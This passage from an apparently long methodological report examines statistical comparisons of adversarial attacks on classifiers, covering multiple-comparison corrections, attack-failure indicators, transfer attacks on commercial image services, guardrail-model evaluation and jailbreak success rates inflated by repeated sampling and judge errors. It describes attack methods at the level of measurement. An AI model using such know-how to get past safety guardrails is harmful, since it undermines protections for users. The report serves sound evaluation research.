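The inferred win counts are enough to put an upper limit on the chance that random swapping makes any of the 36 tests unanimous. The runs came from four experiments: evasion on the digits, evasion on DREBIN, poisoning on the digits and poisoning on the faces. Within each experiment, the unanimous tests all become unanimous under the same two patterns of swaps, which gives four pairs of patterns. The nine other tests can add at most one pair each, for a total of 13. That chance is therefore at most 13 × 2/1,024, or 0.025, whereas Bonferroni's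 limit is 36 × 2/1,024, or 0.070. All 27 unanimous results would pass at the 5% level (calculated here, assuming no ties in those tests). The 9–1 splits would fail in the next round, where the corrected p-value is at least 0.06.

These results therefore remain significant under the strict familywise standard, provided that the correction accounts for the shared runs. The method assumes that swapping the labels for all families together does not change the joint distribution of the differences in the families where regularisation has no effect. This assumption is slightly stronger than the exchangeability that a single sign-flip test needs.

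Hemerik gives a similar example with five cars and ten variables that might be related to fuel consumption. Five cars can be ordered in only 120 ways, and the smallest individual p-value is 1/60. Bonferroni raises this to 1/6, so nothing is significant even at the 10% level. The maximum-statistic method finds two significant correlations at that level. The gain also appears in larger samples. In a dataset on riboflavin production with 4,088 tests, Holm's procedure rejected 53 hypotheses and the permutation method rejected 74.

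Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011), in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*, explain the gain in terms of an "effective" number of tests. If m tests fall into B independent blocks and the tests within each block always agree, the correct threshold is about α/B instead of α/m. They prove that, for a large number of tests with this kind of block structure and few real effects, no single-threshold method can do noticeably better than the Westfall-Young procedure while still controlling the familywise error rate. They also note that when p-values can take only certain values, the sample has to grow with the number of tests, or the threshold drops to zero.

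### Comparisons that nobody counts

All these corrections require the number of tests, and papers often undercount them. An attack experiment involves many choices, including the budget, the attack method, the complexity settings and the dataset. Each alternative that a researcher tried, or would have tried if the first result had been disappointing, adds another chance of a false positive.

Demontis and colleagues attacked the Android apps at every budget from 0 to 30 added features, but tested the white-box results at 5 and the transfer results at 30. On the digits, they tested both at ε = 1. These choices may have been sensible, but they affect the size of the difference. These are the white-box gaps on the digits, in percentage points of attack error:

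| Pair of models | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVMs | 77 | 21 | 0 |
| RBF SVMs | 7 | 15 | 0 |

The gap is largest at ε = 1 for the linear SVMs and at ε = 2 for the RBF SVMs. A researcher who picked the budget ε separately for each pair could report the largest gap for both.

The risk of a false positive grows with the number of comparisons, even with a conservative test. Suppose a researcher tries three budgets, two attacks and two complexity settings, and reports the best of the 12 comparisons. If the models are equally vulnerable and the comparisons are independent, ten-run sign tests will give at least one significant result 23% of the time. Results at neighbouring budgets are strongly correlated, so the true rate would be lower, but it would still exceed the 2.1% for a single test.

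Tuning an algorithm also adds comparisons. Salzberg argues that every adjustment counts as a separate experiment, so a researcher who tries ten combinations of settings should require p ≤ 0.005. Few researchers count their adjustments, and for a well-known algorithm nobody knows how much earlier users tuned it on the same public data. Salzberg cites a survey in which only three of 43 neural-network papers in leading journals used separate data for tuning.

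His solution is to set aside part of the training data as a tuning set. Researchers can adjust the settings on it as often as they like, then retrain on the full training set and use the test data only once. In an attack experiment, the same rule applies to the attacker's settings as well as the classifier's. If researchers adjust the step size or the number of restarts on the test images until the attack breaks model A, and then use the same settings on model B, the comparison is biased against A.

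Benchmarks that many groups share create a problem that no single group can correct. Suppose 100 groups compare two equally good algorithms on independent data. About five will find a difference at the 0.05 level and one at the 0.01 level. Salzberg points out that these groups will publish while the others move on, so readers see only the false positives. Repeating a published experiment on the same benchmark doesn't expose the mistake, because the same data give the same result. Splitting the old data differently doesn't solve this either, so a real replication needs new data.

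### Planning one comparison or testing the whole curve

The simplest remedy is to choose one primary comparison before the experiment and write down the two models, the attack, the budget, the number of runs and the test. The analyst can then test it at the full 5% level, however many other results the paper contains. The other results need a correction or a clear label as exploratory.

An analyst with several important questions can test them in a fixed order, each at the full 5% level, moving on to the next only after a significant result. This keeps the familywise error rate at 5%, because a false rejection can only occur if the first true null hypothesis in the sequence is rejected. The drawback is that one non-significant result ends the sequence, even if a later comparison would have shown a large difference.

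If the budget is the only setting that is hard to choose, a single test can cover the whole curve of attack error against budget. The analyst averages the difference between the two models within each run, over all budgets in a range fixed beforehand, and applies a sign-flip test to the ten averages. For the three budgets in the table, the average gap is 33 points for the linear SVMs and 7 for the RBF SVMs. The test gives one p-value for each pair of models.

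The range of budgets still matters, because budgets at which both models fail completely shrink the average gap. And if one model is more vulnerable to small changes and the other to large ones, the differences can cancel out. The maximum-statistic method can handle such crossing curves. In each run, the analyst swaps the labels of whole curves and records the largest standardised difference at any budget. The models differ significantly at each budget where the observed difference exceeds 95% of these maxima. Because neighbouring budgets give similar results, the correction reduces power only slightly.

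### Comparing several classifiers

A study of ten defences usually has no natural pairs like the high- and low-complexity models. Comparing every defence with every other takes 10 × 9/2 = 45 tests.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) compared ten guardrail models, which are classifiers that detect harmful requests to a language model, on the same 1,445 prompts. Young applied McNemar's test to the 45 pairs of models, with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/45 = 0.0011. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy, 85.3%, and was significantly more accurate than each of the other nine models (p < 0.001).

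Correcting for 45 tests was right even though the main result involves only nine of them, because Young identified the best model from the data and any of the ten could have come first. If Young had planned from the start to compare Qwen3Guard with the other nine models, correcting for nine tests would have been right.

The closest competitor, WildGuard-7B, had an accuracy of 82.8%, with about 36 fewer correct answers. McNemar's test gives p < 0.001 only if the two models disagreed on no more than about 120 prompts (calculated here from the published accuracies). The paper doesn't report the number of disagreements, so readers can't check whether it was that low.

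The correction also doesn't account for the choice of prompts. Qwen3Guard was 91.0% accurate on 1,300 prompts from public datasets but only 33.8% accurate on 145 new prompts written for the study, where WildGuard reached 41.5%. The ranking changed with the prompts, even though it had survived a correction for 45 comparisons. Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have overfitted to public benchmarks or even seen them in training. The two sets of prompts are not directly comparable, however, because the new ones were nearly all harmful and used subtler disguises.

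### The Friedman test and its critics

Demšar recommends a different approach for several classifiers on several datasets. An omnibus test first checks whether there are any differences at all, and post-hoc tests then look for the pairs that differ. His preferred omnibus test is the Friedman test. The analyst ranks the k classifiers on each of N datasets, giving the best one rank 1, and averages the ranks of each classifier. If all classifiers are equally good, their average ranks Rⱼ should be similar. The statistic

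χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) · [Σ Rⱼ² − k(k + 1)²/4]

measures how far apart they are. Demšar advises converting it into a slightly more powerful F statistic.

In his example, four versions of a decision-tree algorithm had average ranks of 3.14, 2.89, 2.00 and 1.96 over 14 datasets. The F statistic was 3.69, above the critical value of 2.85, so the versions were not all equal. The usual post-hoc test, by Peter Nemenyi, declares two classifiers different if their average ranks differ by at least

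CD = q · √(k(k + 1) / (6N)),

where q is a critical value that grows with the number of classifiers. Here CD was 1.25, but even the best and worst versions were only 1.18 apart. The analyst can therefore conclude that some versions differ, but not which ones.

Making fewer comparisons makes it easier to detect significant differences. The standard algorithm had the worst rank, and the other three versions were attempts to improve it by tuning. If the researcher had planned only the three comparisons with the standard version, Holm's procedure would have found two significant improvements (calculated here from the ranks). Demšar therefore advises against testing all pairs when the question is whether a new method beats the existing ones.

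When all pairs matter, García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*, recommend methods that use the logical relations between pairwise comparisons. If A and B differ, C can't be equal to both. With three classifiers, an analyst who has rejected one null hypothesis therefore knows that at most one of the other two can be true, and can test both at the full level α. Holm's procedure would test the next one at α/2. Juliet Shaffer worked out these limits for any number of classifiers. With ten guardrail models, her threshold rises from α/45 to α/36 after the first rejection, while Holm's rises only to α/44.

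García and Herrera compared five classifiers on 30 datasets, which makes ten pairs. They found four differences with Nemenyi's test, five with Holm's procedure and six with Shaffer's. They found eight with Bergmann and Hommel's method, which checks every logically possible combination of true and false hypotheses. This method's computation grows quickly with the number of classifiers, reaching 21,146 combinations for nine, but it gains power without weakening control of the familywise error rate.

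Critics of the Friedman approach object that the result for two classifiers depends on which others are in the study. Suppose A beats B on all ten datasets. If they are the only classifiers, their average ranks differ by 1, well above the critical difference of 0.62. If three classifiers that beat both are added, the ranks of A and B still differ by 1, but the critical difference rises to 1.93, so the result is no longer significant. If the three added classifiers instead fall between A and B, the difference in ranks increases to 4. A sign test on A and B alone, followed by Holm's procedure over all ten pairs, avoids this problem. Its p-value of 0.002 is below Holm's strictest threshold, 0.005.

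Like the sign test, ranks also discard the size of the differences, and rounding the scores can create ties that change the outcome.

The most serious objection to the Friedman test is that its p-value refers to a population from which the datasets are a random sample. In a drug trial where each patient tries several drugs, that population is clear. But datasets of handwritten digits, Android apps and photographs of faces are not a random sample of any population, and researchers usually choose them because they are available. A significant result over a mixed collection of benchmarks therefore has no clear meaning beyond that collection.

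This objection is convincing for datasets but weaker for repeated runs. If an analyst ranks several models by attack error in each of ten runs on the digits, the runs sample a definite population, the possible splits of that pool of images. The Friedman test is then meaningful, although overlapping training sets still make its p-value somewhat too small. With several datasets, it is safer to test each one separately, correct for the number of tests and report how consistent the results are.

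## What a significant difference can show

A difference in attack success can remain significant after every correction for multiple comparisons and still not show that one kind of model is easier to attack. The difference may come from a weak attack, from a feature of the models other than the one under study, or from two success rates that measure different things. More data does not solve these problems and can make a misleading result look more certain.

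### When the attack fails

A better attack might have fooled a model on more inputs, so the measured attack error is only a lower bound on the error under the best possible attack. Comparing the measured errors of two models therefore doesn't show which one would have the higher error under the best possible attack.

Suppose the best possible attack would fool models A and B on the same 600 of 1,000 digits. The analyst's attack fools A on all 600, but it fools B on only 450 of them because B's gradients are misleading. The discordant pairs then split 150 to 0, and McNemar's exact test gives p ≈ 10⁻⁴⁵. This p-value is correct, because this attack does succeed more often on A, but the difference comes from the attack's failure on B and the models are equally vulnerable.

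Most strong attacks follow the input gradient, so a model looks robust if its gradients are useless to an attacker, even when small harmful changes exist. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) lists five common signs of this problem:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks that take many steps.
- Black-box attacks, which don't use the target's gradients, do better than white-box ones.
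- Attacks with an unlimited budget don't reach 100% success.
- Random search finds harmful changes.
- A larger budget doesn't increase success.

Most of these signs are suspicious because an attacker with more information, more steps or a larger budget should do at least as well as one with less. But a model can show none of the five signs and still have misleading gradients. In the paper's example, a defence that adds random noise inside the network showed none of them, yet an attack that averaged the gradient over many random draws broke it.

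The second sign appears in the poisoning results of Demontis and colleagues, where some attacks did more damage through a surrogate than directly. Their white-box poisoning errors therefore understate the vulnerability of at least some models. The evasion results for linear classifiers are much more reliable. The attacker maximises a linear function of the image over a convex set of allowed changes, so following the gradient leads to the best possible attack. If the search converged, a failed attack can't explain the 77-point gap between the two linear SVMs. The search typically converged in about 100 steps, and the limit was 1,000.

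For nonlinear classifiers, Demontis and colleagues started each attack from two different points to reduce the risk of getting stuck. Attacks get stuck more easily on irregular, high-complexity models, but those models still had the larger errors under attack, so any remaining failures probably weakened the result rather than created it.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, describe six ways in which gradient-based attacks fail, with an automatic check for each:

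| Failure | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no usable gradient | The gradient is zero or can't be computed | Approximate the step that causes the problem |
| The gradient is mostly noise | The loss changes sharply between nearly identical inputs | Average over many random draws |
| The attack discards a success | An earlier step fooled the model but the final one doesn't | Keep the best result |
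| The attack stops too early | The loss is still improving in the last steps | Change the step size or add steps |
| The attack ignores part of the defence | The result fools a simplified model but not the real one | Attack the whole defence |
| The attack gets stuck | It fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

The third failure was a programming error in the four most widely used Python attack libraries. Their versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that takes many small steps, returned the input from the last step even if an earlier input had succeeded.

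There is no good estimate of how often such checks change a conclusion. Pintor and colleagues cite 13 defences whose robustness was overestimated, all published after researchers had written guidelines to prevent this. They also re-evaluated seven defences and found that the robustness claims for six further image classifiers might be unreliable. These cases don't give a general rate, because they are not a random sample and researchers have more reason to re-examine a defence they doubt. Researchers also keep finding new causes of overestimated robustness. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes one that differs from the usual kinds of obfuscation.

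Sometimes the checks confirm a result. In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) suspected that earlier studies disagreed about the robustness of large networks because some attacks had failed. They built ten models of increasing size from each architecture, attacked them with PGD, and verified the results with the six indicators and AutoAttack. They found no known attack failures, and the larger networks were still more robust.

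Pintor and colleagues warn that passing every check doesn't rule out a stronger attack, just as passing software tests doesn't prove that a program has no bugs. A firm conclusion needs a lower bound on one model's vulnerability and an upper bound on the other's. If an attack fools model A on 60% of inputs, and a proof shows that no allowed change can fool model B on more than 50%, then A is more vulnerable on those inputs, whatever attacks appear later.

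### Complexity and clean accuracy

Complexity and gradient size are comparable only within a classifier family. The settings that control complexity have no common unit, so nobody can say whether an SVM with C = 100 is more or less complex than a neural network with a weight decay of 0.01. With the loss that Demontis and colleagues used for evasion, multiplying a classifier's output score by ten makes its gradients ten times larger but doesn't change any of its decisions.

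Demontis and colleagues found that nonlinear classifiers tended to be less vulnerable than linear ones. An analyst can test this difference, since attack error has the same meaning for every classifier, but can't attribute it to a difference in complexity, because complexity isn't comparable between families of classifiers. Gradient size isn't comparable between families either, so pooling all the models to correlate it with attack error would be a mistake. Gradient alignment does allow comparisons between families, because it is an angle and doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

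Even among neural networks, whether more complex models are more vulnerable depends on what "complex" means. Demontis and colleagues found that weakly regularised networks were more vulnerable, while Gupta and colleagues found that networks with more parameters were less vulnerable. Both results can be true, since a network can have many parameters and strong regularisation.

Clean accuracy is another possible confounder, because attack error includes mistakes the model makes without any attack. Demontis and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing pairs of models with similar accuracy, which is harder when the models come from different families. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) published the accuracies of 36 image classifiers after adversarial training (training on attacked images). The table compares two of these classifiers, a small and a large vision transformer,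 under a PGD attack that could change each pixel by one brightness level out of 255. Its figures were calculated for this report from the published accuracies.

| Measure | ViT-Tiny/32 | ViT-Large/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Error without attack | 49.9% | 27.7% |
| Error under attack | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| Points added by the attack | 16.1 | 17.7 |
| Share of correct answers lost | 32% | 24% |

On 50,000 images, a gap of about 21 points in attack error would be significant by any method, but the gap was already 22 points before the attack. The attack added slightly more errors to the large model, although the small model lost a larger share of its correct answers. "Easier to attack" could refer to any of the last three rows, and the analyst has to choose one before seeing the results.

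### Surrogate depth and commercial image services

A result can also hold for the models in an experiment but not for others. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested several laboratory findings on the commercial image services of Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. Their main surrogates were ResNets, a common type of image network, with 18, 34 or 50 layers. They trained each depth with and without pretraining and on three versions of the data, for a total of 18 surrogates. Nine attacks and four services gave 18 × 9 × 4 = 648 observations for object recognition. Each observation was the share of 200 altered images that a service misclassified.

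Mao and colleagues fitted a linear regression with separate terms for service, pretraining, data, attack and depth. Each depth coefficient is the average difference from the 18-layer surrogates with the other factors held fixed. For both 34 and 50 layers it was 0.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.3. The 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8 points, which makes a large average effect of depth unlikely. The true uncertainty is greater, because the 648 observations share 18 surrogates and 200 images. The choice of service and attack had much larger effects than depth.

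In a second task, recognising a person's gender, 50-layer surrogates did about two points worse than 18-layer ones (p < 0.01). Two smaller experiments on object recognition favoured a medium depth. Against a target the researchers ran themselves, 34-layer surrogates beat both 18-layer ones (p = 0.028) and 50-layer ones (p = 0.035). Against the commercial services, attacks from a 16-layer surrogate in another network family, VGG, succeeded 7.8 points more often than those from an 11-layer one (p < 0.001).

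Mao and colleagues conclude that a suitable depth is better than a lower or higher one, but the VGG result is weak evidence for this. A real advantage of medium depth should have helped the 13- or 19-layer network, but both were within 0.1 points of the 11-layer one. Mao and colleagues also seem to have trained only one network at each depth, so the result may be peculiar to that 16-layer network.

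Mao and colleagues have a table that marks their results as inconsistent with the finding of Demontis and colleagues that attacks from simpler surrogates transfer better. In their discussion of related work, they instead call their result "a complement" to that finding. The second description is better, because Demontis and colleagues mostly varied regularisation while keeping the architecture fixed, whereas Mao and colleagues varied the number of layers and parameters. The new results show that "use a simpler surrogate" is poor general advice if "simpler" means "shallower", but Mao and colleagues didn't test whether stronger regularisation helps. The two studies agree that attacks transfer better when the target's input gradients are larger, which Mao and colleagues found in local tests.

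### Which surrogates transfer best

Other studies suggest that smoothness matters more than size. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) found that attacks transferred much better from networks whose training stopped early than from fully trained ones, and recommends surrogates whose loss has low curvature. This fits the evasion results of Demontis and colleagues, since stopping early often regularises a network. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) argues that transfer depends on both the surrogate's smoothness and how similar its gradients are to the target's. A training method that improves one but worsens the other can therefore increase or reduce transfer.

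This may explain why results on robust surrogates, which are trained to resist attacks, vary so much. In *RobustBlack* (2024), standard surrogates had success rates 35 percentage points higher on average than robust ones against an ordinary network, but robust surrogates did better by six points against robust targets.

Awad and colleagues found that attacks from adversarially trained surrogates did better against both adversarially trained and standard targets. These attacks reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained targets to 13%, compared with 48% for attacks from standard surrogates. They reduced the accuracy of standard targets to 27%, compared with 33%. The disagreement with *RobustBlack* over standard targets may be due to the strength of the training. Awad and colleagues trained their surrogates to resist changes of only two brightness levels, then attacked with changes of up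 to 16. They also used only four surrogate architectures, so a sign test over architectures couldn't give a p-value below 0.125, even if all four agreed.

Fenaux and colleagues calculated their weak correlations only across surrogates that already had a defence, so the results are consistent with a difference between defended and undefended surrogates. An attacker can also use more than one surrogate. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) improves transfer by looking for altered images that fool several different surrogates and still fool them after small further changes.

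### Success rates that measure different things

Mao and colleagues also found large differences between the commercial services. The average misclassification rate was 23% for Google and 6% for Alibaba (p < 0.001). But the services return several labels with confidence scores, so the researchers had to decide which labels to count. They ignored labels with scores of 50% or less for Google and Amazon, and 10% or less for Alibaba and Baidu, because the services assign scores differently. The misclassification rates depend partly on these choices, so the researchers discourage readers from using the rates to rank the services.

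*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) develops this concern into a general argument. It treats an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, a researcher has to specify what counts as success, which goals the attacker might have, what resources the attacker has and how several attempts combine into one result. A comparison is meaningful if it makes sense to compare the two underlying probabilities and if the measured rates estimate them accurately. The paper gives the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. A large enough trial would find a significant difference, but that difference would not be evidence that the new treatment is better.

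Their main examples are jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a language model comply with a harmful request. In one study, a method called Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89% and a rival, GCG, had 31%. Generation Exploitation sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model selected the most promising of the 392 responses. GCG got one response per request. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

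1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

For p = 0.01 and K = 392, this is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98. A request that works on 1% of attempts therefore has a 98% chance of counting as a success when the attacker has 392 attempts. With 100 requests per method, the gap between 89% and 31% would be about ten standard errors. A test would rightly reject the hypothesis that the two rates are equal, but it would not show that Generation Exploitation is the better attack.

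Two systems can have the same success rate for single attempts and very different rates for repeated ones. Suppose one system always complies with 20% of requests and never with the rest, while another has a 20% chance of complying with any request on each attempt. Both have a single-attempt rate of 20%, but the share of requests that succeed at least once in 49 attempts is still 20% for the first system and almost 100% for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in an experiment with Llama 2 models. Making the responses more random left the single-attempt rate near 20% over most settings but greatly increased the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts.

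Repeating a request can succeed almost as often as a sophisticated attack. One study sampled 50 responses to each unmodified request, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had a success rate of 88% on the same model, although the two studies judged success slightly differently. Attack errors on image classifiers are likewise not comparable if an attacker tries ten random starting points on model A and only one on model B.

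### Errors by the judge

Whether a jailbreak succeeded is often a matter of judgement, and researchers usually leave the decision to another model. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that this judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. The expected measured rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% on average. These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second. The second system's measured rate is higher because more of the judge's mistakes on it are false successes.

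More data makes this false difference more significant. The table shows what an unpaired test would give if the measured rates were exactly 46% and 60%:

| Responses per system | 95% interval for the difference, in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −5 to 33 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.3 to 27.7 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 10 to 18 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The true difference is zero. The interval contains zero with 50 responses but excludes it by a wide margin with 1,000. A larger sample reduces random error, so the estimate converges on the wrong value of 14 points.

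The remedy is to measure the judge's errors separately for each system, for example by having people label a sample of its responses. Solving the formula for the true rate gives

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

which returns 0.5 for both systems here. The estimates of TPR and FPR have their own uncertainty, so the corrected interval is wider.

Judges' error rates can differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. The requests can also be invalid. In one set of ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one whose answer would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy.

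### Differences too small to matter

With enough images, any nonzero difference becomes significant, so a fair comparison with a strong attack can still find a trivial one. Suppose two models face the same 100,000 attacked images and disagree on 5,000, split 2,600 to 2,400. McNemar's test gives p = 0.005, but the attack errors differ by only 0.2 percentage points.

In *Is p-value < 0.05 enough?*, Neumann, Plastino and colleagues (2020) studied how often statistical significance and effect size lead to different conclusions. They ran 1,509 paired t-tests on the accuracies of common classifiers, using cross-validation with 10, 20 or 30 folds. They measured effect size with Cohen's d, the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, and called values below 0.5 small. On average, 0% of comparisons were significant but small with 10 folds, 1.4% with 20 and 9.6% with 30.

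This increase follows largely from the formula d = |t|/√n. With ten folds, a result is significant only if |t| is above 2.26, which puts d above 0.72, so the effect can't be small. With 30 folds, a d of 0.37 is enough. The opposite disagreement, a medium-sized effect that was not significant, occurred only with ten folds, in 8.8% of comparisons.

Like the win probability in the sign test, Cohen's d depends on the variation between runs, so a tiny gap in attack error can count as large if it is consistent across runs. Neumann and colleagues found that none of the nine articles in the journal *Machine Learning* that tested classifiers for significance in 2017 reported an effect size.

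A confidence interval in percentage points gives a range of plausible sizes for the gap between the models. In the example with 100,000 images, it runs from 0.06 to 0.34 points. If the margin was fixed at two points beforehand, as in the equivalence test described earlier, the models are practically equal despite the p-value of 0.005, because the whole interval is within the margin. If the whole interval were above two points, the difference would be both significant and large enough to matter. If the interval contained two points, it would remain unclear whether the difference was large enough to matter.

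The analyst can also include the margin in a permutation test by subtracting it from every difference before flipping the signs. In the invented ten-run example from the section on permutation tests, the mean difference was 5.3 points. The one-sided p-value is 0.004 for a margin of zero, 0.021 for two points and 0.060 for three. The data support a difference of more than two points, but not of more than three, at the one-sided level of 0.025, which corresponds to a two-sided test at 5%.

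The margin has to come from the practical decision. For a malware detector, it could be the smallest gain in robustness that would justify retraining. An analyst who chooses the margin after seeing the interval can make almost any difference look important or trivial.
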